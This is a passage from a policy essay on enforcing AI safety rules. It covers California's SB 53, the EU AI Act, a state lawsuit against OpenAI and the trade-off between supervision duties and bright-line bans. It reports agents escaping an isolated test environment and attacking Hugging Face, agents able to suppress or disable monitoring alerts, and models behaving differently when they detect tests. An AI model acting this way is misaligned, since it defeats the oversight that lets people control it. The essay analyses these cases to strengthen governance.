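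SB 53's protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to outside evaluators. If a safety researcher told Apollo that nobody on duty at weekends could halt an agent, the Act would not clearly protect her, although it might if she told the Attorney General. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had worked closely with METR, and the Act might not have protected their conversations with METR, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Legislators could close this gap by adding evaluators to the list of protected recipients, or a company could close it by contract.

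### A dispute over OpenAI's own framework

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. As Nolan reports, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with that rating, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have these safeguards when it released the model.

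OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous, but said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI said that its tests had not shown long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex and that its internal experts agreed. It also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests while it developed better ones.

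Outsiders can judge part of this dispute because the framework is public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the documents were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This seems fair, since OpenAI wrote the framework and chose the release date. Contract law often interprets ambiguous terms against the party that drafted them, but SB 53 contains no such rule.

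It is harder to judge from outside whether the model had long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but an investigator would also need to know which tests OpenAI used, what score would have counted as long-range autonomy, and whether staff set that score before seeing the results. The Attorney General could demand those records. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

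Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says SB 53 sets a low floor because a company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. A company can therefore make compliance easier by promising less, as it could under the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues propose.

### Bills and laws on independent audits

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. SB 813, one of two other California bills introduced in 2025 that dealt with who would do such work, proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers. As introduced, it would have let certified developers use their certificates as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have given developers a strong reason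 to invite scrutiny, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. If certification relied mainly on documents, a company could have had this defence even while its monitors were switched off.

AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency. Anyone who suspected an AI auditor of fabricating evidence, as a whistleblower accused Delve of doing, could have reported this or other misconduct to the agency. Enrolment wouldn't have shown that an auditor was competent.

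New York's RAISE Act comes into force on 1 January 2027. It largely follows SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline for reporting a safety incident, 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred. The shorter deadline would not make a company discover incidents sooner. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An audit that only checked whether a company's framework had the contents the law requires would reveal little that the public couldn't find out. An audit that tested a control protocol across the whole year would resemble the second or third assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose, and would probably cost $1 million or more.

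### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, neither written for AI, and doesn't mention SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is something that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

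The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning it believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

Several of the allegations concern a difference between what OpenAI said it did and what it did. The last column below suggests what an investigator might ask for.

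| OpenAI's position, as the state describes it | What the state alleges | Records that could test the allegation |
|---|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | Security alerts and the notes of staff on call, May to July |
| Its test environments could prevent models from breaking out | The environment was flawed and exploitable | Network settings and the results of any isolation tests |
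| It monitored its models robustly | There were alarming gaps in monitoring, and it learned of its loss of control days late | Monitoring coverage for each type of test |
| It had internal policies for its testing | It did not comply with them | The policies and the approvals for each test |

These allegations support the claim that OpenAI misled people. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state would need to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that any particular person relied on them. The case would therefore depend on exactly what OpenAI wrote and whether it was true at the time. Evidence that OpenAI left hacking tests unmonitored would count against a claim of constant oversight of its experimental models, but would not make a claim to monitor internal coding agents false.

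The nuisance claim depends less on OpenAI's promises. California argues that the dangers unsafe testing created for businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighed the testing's social value. A developer could protect itself from a deception claim by publishing almost nothing about its safeguards, but it could still face a nuisance claim if its agents kept breaking into other people's computers. California would have to persuade the court that the harm was serious and unreasonable, and OpenAI may argue that a risk of future attacks isn't enough.

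### The 80 reported losses of control

The most widely reported number in the complaint comes from OpenAI, which the state says recently admitted that it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

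IBTimes UK cautions that the 80 cases are ones OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Without a list, an outsider can't tell how many involved an agent breaking into a server and how many involved an agent visiting a website it should have left alone. No one can calculate a rate without the number of tests, either. Eighty cases in a thousand tests would be alarming, while 80 in ten million might mean that OpenAI had searched unusually carefully. The state could learn much more from the date of each case, how staff discovered it, how long the agent continued, and which records OpenAI searched.

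California says it asked for this kind of detail and did not get it. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence) with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can hold many briefings without providing a full list of incidents. OpenAI also says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

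According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, but in its August report OpenAI had attributed the discovery to an alert from one of its own security tools. The two accounts may refer to different events, such as the escape from the test environment and the attack itself. The alerts and emails, with their original timestamps, would probably resolve the discrepancy.

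### OpenAI's response and the cost of candour

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the Hugging Face hack, strengthened its safeguards, and created a way to identify agents acting against its instructions or goals (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

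Similar failures at other companies might help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but they would not rebut the claim that it described its own monitoring inaccurately. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer organisation Public Citizen and two others have also sued OpenAI, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, under the same law in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property, so this suit may be harder to get started.

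A more serious worry is that the state relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites an October report in which OpenAI revealed that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers may conclude it is safer not to publish such findings.

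An honest report of a failure isn't by itself deceptive. The legal risk comes mainly from earlier assurances that the report contradicts, so a company that had described its monitoring accurately would face less of it. Courts and regulators could further encourage honesty by reducing penalties for companies that disclose failures promptly.

After the attack, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments and investing significantly more in intervening quickly when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If those claims turn out to be false, they could become evidence too.

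### What a lawsuit could uncover

Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Lawyers can demand documents, send written questions that the other side must answer under oath, and question witnesses in person. If OpenAI refused a proper request, the judge could order it to comply and punish it if it still refused.

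Legal discovery could produce evidence that embedded evaluators at OpenAI don't get, including internal messages and sworn testimony. A lawyer could ask an engineer under oath why nobody stopped the run on 27 June, then compare the answer with the engineer's messages to colleagues that night. The engineer might still misremember or lie, but lying under oath is a crime.

Lawyers can obtain only records that still exist. Myrow reports that 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, which should stop routine deletion from destroying evidence. In a multistate letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and others objected that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. Lawyers could therefore request records showing whether anyone tried to reach the internet from inside the environment before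 the tests began, and what happened.

The public may see much less of the evidence than the lawyers do. Judges often allow companies to keep trade secrets under seal, and Myrow notes that a settlement before trial could prevent a fuller public account. The process is also slow. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the industry, but she warns that such investigations can take years. If a trial in 2028 examined an earlier monitoring system, outsiders would learn little about the one running by then.

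The penalties look small beside the cost of developing frontier AI. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, OpenAI Group would owe $200,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every person who received one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

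A court order to change OpenAI's practices could matter more than either. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit aims to make the company implement monitoring systems and secure test environments. An order could require OpenAI to report monitoring coverage for every platform, halt a test if staff can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes, and give an independent monitor access to the logs. The monitor could then use samples and planted cases to test compliance. If the order required only "adequate" monitoring, the two sides could spend years arguing about whether OpenAI had obeyed.

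### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful ones have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. A developer that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, which could be hundreds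 of times the penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

The Commission would probably learn more about a control protocol from documents than from evaluating the model. It could ask what share of agent activity a developer monitors on each platform, how often staff exceed their response-time limits, and what happened after the last ten serious alerts. It could follow up on vague answers, but it would still have to check what it was told against records that the developer's monitoring team didn't produce.

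A developer can use the Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model covered. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators in most cases, and to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The public may get only summaries. Developers can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but they must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

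### Whether EU law covers purely internal use

Most duties in the AI Act begin when a company places a model on the EU market or puts an AI system into service. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point. On a narrow reading, a model used only by its developer's staff in California falls outside the Act. Kwon and Casper's criticism that legal duties mostly start with external release would then apply to Europe as well.

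The argument for wider coverage draws on recital 97, part of the explanatory text at the start of the Act. It states that the duties for models should not apply to "purely internal processes that are not essential" for providing a product or service to others, as long as nobody's rights are affected. This suggests that the duties might apply to some internal uses. For example, if an unreleased model writes and tests most of the code for a chatbot that Europeans pay for, a regulator could argue that the model's work is essential to the service. The developer could reply that another model or its human engineers could do the same work, and that a recital helps lawyers interpret the Act but can't create a duty on its own.

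The dispute over recital 97 matters less for models that a company eventually releases. The Code of Practice covers risks throughout a model's life, so the Commission could ask how a developer monitored a model before launch. The hardest case is a model that never reaches the market, or reaches it only after months of internal use. If a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack stayed in-house permanently, the Commission might have to win the dispute before it could demand any information about it.

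### Logs kept by ordinary businesses

The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a company claimed that a recruiter could overrule its software, an inspector could check whether the recruiter had permission to do so and how often she had done it.

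These duties don't yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

Even then, many business agents will fall outside the rules. A coding agent isn't high-risk just because it has broad access to a company's systems. The six-month minimum is enough for an audit covering March to August only if the auditor starts promptly. Article 12 doesn't require tamper-evident logs.

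### The White House accord

Unlike these laws, the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is voluntary, and NPR describes it as nonbinding. NDTV Profit reported that month that the companies had agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. A signatory that never appointed an auditor would break its commitment, but that alone would not be illegal.

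The accord could still have some legal effect through the companies' own publicity. If a signatory told customers that an outside auditor had confirmed its monitoring of internal agents, when the auditor had only read the written policy, California could challenge that statement under the Unfair Competition Law, even though nobody can enforce the accord. The state would have much less basis for a challenge if a company signed the accord and said nothing more about it.

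## Enforcing operational safeguards compared with enforcing bright-line prohibitions

Most legal duties on AI developers concern how they manage their systems. SB 53, for example, lets a large developer choose its own safety plan but requires it to follow that plan. Some researchers and campaigners would rather ban the most dangerous systems altogether, mainly for safety reasons, but a ban might also be cheaper to enforce. An inspector checking only whether a forbidden system exists might not need the samples, planted cases and interviews used to check a control protocol.

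An operational safeguard, such as monitoring or logging, is something a company must do continuously. A bright-line prohibition forbids a defined act or system, however well the company manages it. Prohibitions are easier to enforce when inspectors can readily recognise the forbidden thing and it leaves traces outside the company. Autonomous agents working inside an AI developer don't meet either condition well.

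### The case for forbidding some systems

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of agent. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, it determines which developer-written path the program takes. At the third, it also determines which tools the program uses, and at the fourth, which steps the program takes and when it stops. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code. The paper defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints", and argues that developers should not build any.

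Mitchell and colleagues prefer semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control. Their main reason is that risk grows as people give up control. At the four lower levels of autonomy, developers decide which code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might cause a breach that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error only by comparing separate warning systems.

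The researchers worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked 17 months after the paper appeared. The attack supports their warning about agents that get past their limits. Their claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is harder to assess, because developers now use many agents that write and run code, and it isn't obvious which of them count as fully autonomous.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer. The campaign doesn't endorse a particular list of bans, but its examples include AI control of nuclear launches, systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human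 authorisation, and systems that people can't immediately shut down if they lose control of them. It proposes a treaty, national regulators with powers to license and audit, and an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A treaty would make it harder for companies to escape a ban by moving to a more lenient country.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of international meetings of AI scientists, would require developers to demonstrate convincingly that they won't cross a red line, using rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A regulator could then act against a company that failed to demonstrate this, without first having to find a breach. But somebody would still have to judge the demonstration. For internal agents, much of the evidence would concern permissions,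 isolation and monitoring, which an auditor of a control protocol also has to examine.

### The case for supervised use

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for regulating how companies manage AI. They compare this kind of regulation to a leash, which allows movement as long as somebody is holding it, rather than a guardrail, which is a fixed barrier. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for regulators to set its paths in advance, and that rigid barriers would sacrifice some of its benefits.

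The theory behind this approach is older. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three ways to regulate a firm. A technology-based rule specifies equipment or methods, and suits industries in which firms are alike and their methods are stable. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a maximum level of pollution, and works if the regulator can measure that result cheaply. If neither condition holds, the regulator can use management-based regulation, which requires each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for dealing with them and, usually, carry it out.

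AI agents seem to fit that third case. Developers run them on different platforms and change the models often. The most important result is the absence of serious misbehaviour, which a regulator can't measure easily because well-concealed sabotage may look like ordinary work.

Management-based regulation can backfire if it requires firms to act on problems but not to look for them. Coglianese and Lazer give an example in which a firm has a 10 per cent chance of finding a change that would save it $1 million, so looking is worth $100,000 on average, before counting the cost of looking. If the firm also has a 10 per cent chance of finding a measure that benefits only the public, and a regulator would force it to adopt that measure at a cost of $2 million, looking loses the firm $100,000 on average. The firm then has a reason not to look. An AI company that had to halt its agents whenever its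 monitoring found a problem would have a similar reason to monitor less. The regulator therefore has to check whether the company is monitoring adequately as well as whether it acts on what it finds.

American food safety rules show how hard it can be to enforce operational safeguards. Since the late 1990s, many meat, poultry and fish processors have had to keep records and follow a plan that identifies the points where contamination could occur and sets a limit for each. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors continuously present in meat and poultry plants, but they could check only whether staff followed the plan, not whether the plan was sound. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, nearly always because the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors only once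 a year. In about half of those inspections, the production line it had selected wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

Salmonella in meat and poultry nevertheless fell by about 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product, after the rules came in. Coglianese and Lazer caution that such before-and-after figures don't rule out other causes, but the rules may have done some good even though many plants followed them badly. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can help protect the environment but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be society's main approach. This unreliability is a more serious limitation for AI, because a food regulator can count contaminated samples and correct its mistakes, whereas the worst AI accidents may be too rare to learn from in this way.

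### The cost of writing a rule and the cost of applying it

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares two ways of writing a law. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles what the law requires before people act. A standard, such as "drive carefully", leaves a court or regulator to work out the details afterwards. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more each time someone interprets or applies them.

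A rule therefore makes most sense when people will apply it often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it costs €2 million more to define "fully autonomous agent" precisely than to require "adequate supervision", but that the definition saves €20,000 in lawyers' and experts' time per case. The rule would pay for itself after 100 cases. A regulator might never bring 100 cases against the few frontier developers, but each developer also has to decide how the law applies to its own deployments, and those decisions count toward the 100. But if new designs made the definition obsolete every year, the regulator would have to pay for a new one each time.

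Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to obey a law if they can easily work out how it applies to them. If the law forbade unlogged agents, an engineer whose manager asked her to start one would know at once that the request was illegal. If the law required only adequate supervision, she might have to ask a lawyer, and she would be less sure that she had anything to report.

But a prohibition isn't necessarily a rule in Kaplow's sense. "Never deploy an unreasonably dangerous agent" is a prohibition, but its content is unclear until somebody judges what is unreasonable. "A person must open every serious flag within 30 minutes" is an operational safeguard and also a fairly precise rule, provided the law says which flags are serious. So some of the advantages people attribute to bans come from precise wording, and a well-drafted safeguard can have them too.

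### What inspectors have to see and prove

The work of enforcing a prohibition also depends on whether the violation is public. A public chatbot that pretends to be human and a forbidden type of internal agent would both breach a clear prohibition, but an inspector would need very different access to find them.

| | Duty to monitor internal agents | Ban on chatbots that pretend to be human | Ban on a type of internal agent |
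|---|---|---|---|
| What to observe | Logs, flags and responses throughout a period | The chatbot's answers | Every platform that runs agents, and what each agent can do |
| How often | Continuously, or at random times | Occasionally | Repeatedly, because permissions can change in minutes |
| Access | Internal records, live systems and staff | An ordinary customer account | Internal records and live systems, plus evidence that the list of platforms is complete |
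| Judgement | Whether the monitoring is good enough | Usually little | Whether the agent meets the definition |
| Proof of a breach | Usually a pattern of failures | A recorded conversation | A running agent or its records, and an argument about the definition |

Coglianese and Lazer explain why some rules require more frequent inspections than others. An occasional visit may be enough to confirm that a factory has installed refrigeration equipment, because the equipment will probably still be there the next day. To check that staff keep surfaces clean, an inspector may need to be present almost all the time, since they might clean only when she is watching. Monitoring AI agents is more like cleaning, because a deployer could do it only while being audited.

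If a monitor fails on 5 per cent of the events it should handle, an inspector needs 59 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. She needs only one check to find a forbidden system that runs constantly at the only site she has to visit, provided she recognises it.

A breach of a ban may also be easier to prove, because one forbidden system is enough, whereas one failure by a monitor may be within what the law permits. Suppose the law lets a company miss its deadline for 5 per cent of serious flags. An inspector who checks 59 flags would need to find at least seven late ones to conclude, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that the company was over the limit. If the company was missing 10 per cent, twice what the law allows, she would find seven or more only about 38 per cent of the time. A law that required a response to every serious flag by the deadline would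 solve this problem, because any late response would be a breach, but it would also punish companies for trivial lapses.

The advantage of a ban shrinks quickly if the inspector doesn't know where to look. Suppose the forbidden agent runs constantly, but on only one of a company's 50 platforms, and she would recognise it 80 per cent of the time when checking that platform. Each check of a random platform has a 1.6 per cent chance of exposing it. She would need 186 independent checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding it, about three times as many as for the faulty monitor. If the agent ran on a platform missing from her list, checking the listed platforms would never find it.

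An inspector enforcing a ban on internal agents would therefore still have to test whether the company's records are complete, which Brundage and colleagues expect only from their more expensive audits. She would not have to measure how well the monitor works, but she would probably still need an expensive search for activity the company failed to list.

### Definitions that depend on the safeguards

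A definition of autonomy would have to work even when an agent's design changes slightly. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a coding agent is fully autonomous only if it can go beyond predefined constraints. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were writing and running code in an environment meant to isolate them, and they got out. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have been violating a ban based on this definition the day before.

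If the definition required constraints only on paper, OpenAI could have complied even though its isolation didn't work. If the constraints also had to hold in practice, an inspector would have to test the isolation and the agents' permissions, so enforcing the ban would require much of the audit it was supposed to replace. Mitchell and colleagues recognise the need for this work and call for new methods to verify that agents stay within their limits and can't override them.

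A broader ban could cover any agent that writes new code and runs it, which is how their table describes the highest level. Inspectors could apply this ban more easily, but it would forbid ordinary coding agents, even closely supervised ones. An exception for agents whose code a person approves would bring back the difficulty. One company might have an engineer read each change before it runs, while another might have an engineer approve a thousand changes at a time. To tell the two apart, an inspector would need to know what each engineer read and for how long.

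The proposed ban on self-improvement without explicit human authorisation has a similar weakness. A manager could sign a general authorisation in January that covered everything the agents did until December. A regulator could forbid such blanket approvals, but would then have to say how specific an approval must be and check that approvers understood what they were approving.

### Nuclear tests and nuclear materials

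Supporters of AI bans often point to arms control. Its record shows that two equally clear prohibitions can be very different to verify.

The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions has never come into force, but its monitoring network already operates. Around 300 stations and laboratories measure vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and air, and traces of radioactive material. The network detected all six of the tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, without any inspector entering the country. Instruments thousands of kilometres away can record the ground vibrations from a nuclear explosion of that size.

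The monitoring network is not sensitive enough to rule out very small nuclear explosions. In 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably conducting tests that a complete ban would prohibit. Russia denied it, and the network's data could not settle the dispute.

It is harder to verify that a country isn't secretly taking plutonium from its civilian nuclear industry to make weapons. This is a bright-line prohibition, but enforcing it resembles auditing an operational safeguard, because the IAEA has to compare records with measurements, seal containers, install cameras and send inspectors. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb. A large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel might handle 8,000 kilograms a year. If its measurements were accurate to within 1 per cent, an annual balance would be uncertain by 80 kilograms,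 enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors partly make up for this by balancing the books more often and watching the plant continuously.

An AI company's internal use of agents is much more like the plutonium plant than the test explosion. Some other AI bans, such as a ban on the largest training runs, might be easier to verify from outside, because the data centres involved use enormous amounts of electricity and are hard to hide. But an agent with forbidden permissions may run on the same computers as a permitted one, and outsiders might notice it only after it harmed someone.

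The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. That total excludes any weapons a country did not declare. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but the convention's own investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018. Inspectors of AI companies would have the same problem if a company left a platform off its list.

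### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen managed to break a clear numerical limit for years. American law limited the nitrogen oxides a diesel car could emit, and regulators measured them in a standard laboratory test. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the test conditions and switched the emission controls fully on. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The company installed such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

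The law set a numerical limit on emissions, so regulators did not need to judge whether Volkswagen's were reasonable. It also specifically prohibited defeat devices, the kind of software Volkswagen used. Enforcement was weak because regulators relied on a predictable test, which the cars passed.

Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the cheating by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable test equipment on board. They published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and carried out a recall, but regulators kept testing. The company admitted using a defeat device only in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. Even though the limit was precise and the measurements were far above it, regulators took more than a year to establish the cause.

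The researchers could do this because anyone could obtain one of the cars and drive it. Outsiders can't borrow an AI company's internal agents and watch them at work. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, even if nobody programmed them to. An inspector enforcing a ban on dangerous behaviour would therefore need both test results and evidence from ordinary use, which for internal agents is mostly in the company's logs.

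Once the facts were clear, the precise law helped. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in U.S. criminal and civil penalties. A clear prohibition can make a case easier to win, and the threat of a large penalty may deter other companies, but neither makes a breach easier to discover.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains both prohibitions and continuing duties. Article 5 bans practices including some kinds of social scoring, building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, and using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in schools. These bans have applied since February 2025, well before the delayed duties on high-risk systems. They cover the use of a system as well as its sale, so an employer can break them with software it uses only internally.

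The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small companies). That is more than twice the maximum for most of the continuing duties. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of €1.4 billion instead of €600 million. A larger fine could partly make up for a lower chance of detection, but it doesn't make breaches easier to find.

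Some of the bans are less clear than they look. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban on inferring emotions has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, so an inspector who found such software at a factory would have to decide whether safety was its real purpose. The European Commission needed more than 100 pages of guidelines to explain Article 5. In them, it interprets the emotion ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but not from written text. An employer that analyses the tone of its call-centre workers' voices might therefore be breaking the law, while one that analyses transcripts of the same calls probably isn't.

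The continuing duties require even more judgement, because an inspector has to decide, for example, whether the person overseeing a high-risk system has enough competence and authority. But some of these duties are precise, such as keeping the previous six months of logs.

Article 5 doesn't ban fully autonomous agents. None of its prohibitions depends on how independently a system works, so a coding agent with broad permissions and no supervision could fall outside all of them.

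By late 2026 no authority appeared to have announced a fine under Article 5, so there is little evidence about what the bans cost to enforce. Fines became available only in August 2025. As with the missing notices under New York's Local Law 144, the absence of announced fines doesn't show whether companies are complying.

Older privacy cases suggest that enforcement can be difficult even after a regulator has proved its case. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of face images from the internet. France's data protection authority fined it €20 million in 2022 and another €5.2 million the next year because it had sent no proof that it had complied. Regulators in Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have also fined the company.

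### Forbidding an agent run that leaves no log

Legislators could attach bright lines to particular safeguards, as an alternative to a general duty to supervise agents or a ban on autonomous ones. For example, they could forbid any agent run that isn't recorded in a log the agent can't alter. An inspector who compared the log with computing records and found a run missing from the log would have found a breach, without having to decide whether the agent was fully autonomous or whether the company's monitoring was adequate.

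Other safeguards could have bright lines too:

| Rule | How an inspector could check it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No agent run without a log | Match computing records with the log | Whether anybody examines the log |
| No agents on a platform missing from the list given to the auditor | Search computing, network and billing records for others | How well the company monitors the listed platforms |
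| No agent with permission to change its own monitoring | Inspect permission settings and test them safely | Whether staff or a software fault could switch monitoring off |
| No run that continues 30 minutes after a serious alert unless staff have shown it to be false | Compare the times of alerts and shutdowns | Alerts that the monitor never raised, or that staff wrongly dismissed |

Under the rule about unlisted platforms, failing to declare a platform would itself be a breach, so an inspector who found one wouldn't have to show that anything dangerous had happened there. Car makers selling in the United States had a similar duty to tell regulators about software that altered a car's emission controls, and Volkswagen broke it for years. A disclosure rule therefore doesn't remove the need to search, but it makes a discovery easier to act on.

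A strict logging rule would have to allow for faults. Suppose a logging service fails for two days and a company's agents make 50,000 unrecorded calls to a model. Treating each call as a separate breach could produce an absurd fine and give the company a strong reason to hide the outage. The law could instead excuse a company that stopped the affected agents within, say, 15 minutes, and fine it for every hour they kept running after that. A platform that required a log receipt for every run could stop the agents automatically.

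Companies would have to pay to put their records into a common form, but software could then match every run, and the inspector could spend her time on the exceptions and on checking that the computing records were complete. An auditor could use the same records to calculate monitoring coverage, so the money would also pay for part of an ordinary audit.

American food regulators have also combined the two approaches. The Department of Agriculture required meat plants to plan for their own hazards and set limits for Salmonella and E. coli. In 2001 an appeals court ruled that the Salmonella limits went beyond the department's powers, partly because they applied to contamination already in the meat when it arrived. Legislators writing bright lines for AI should similarly make each company responsible only for what it controls. For instance, a business that buys an agent shouldn't be penalised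 for missing records that only its supplier could have kept.

A few such rules could make supervision much easier to check, but a long list would recreate the problem that led regulators to management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer warn that very specific requirements limit a firm's freedom to adapt, while vague ones are hard to enforce consistently. For example, a company required to log every run can still redesign its monitor, but a rule specifying the monitor's software might prevent the company from installing a better one.

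Conditional bans are another kind of hybrid. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes OpenAI's commitment to halt further development of models above a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The requirement to stop is clear, but somebody has to judge whether a model has reached that level, and later whether the safeguards are good enough to resume. If the developer makes both judgements, outsiders will need the same evidence about its safeguards as they would without the ban.

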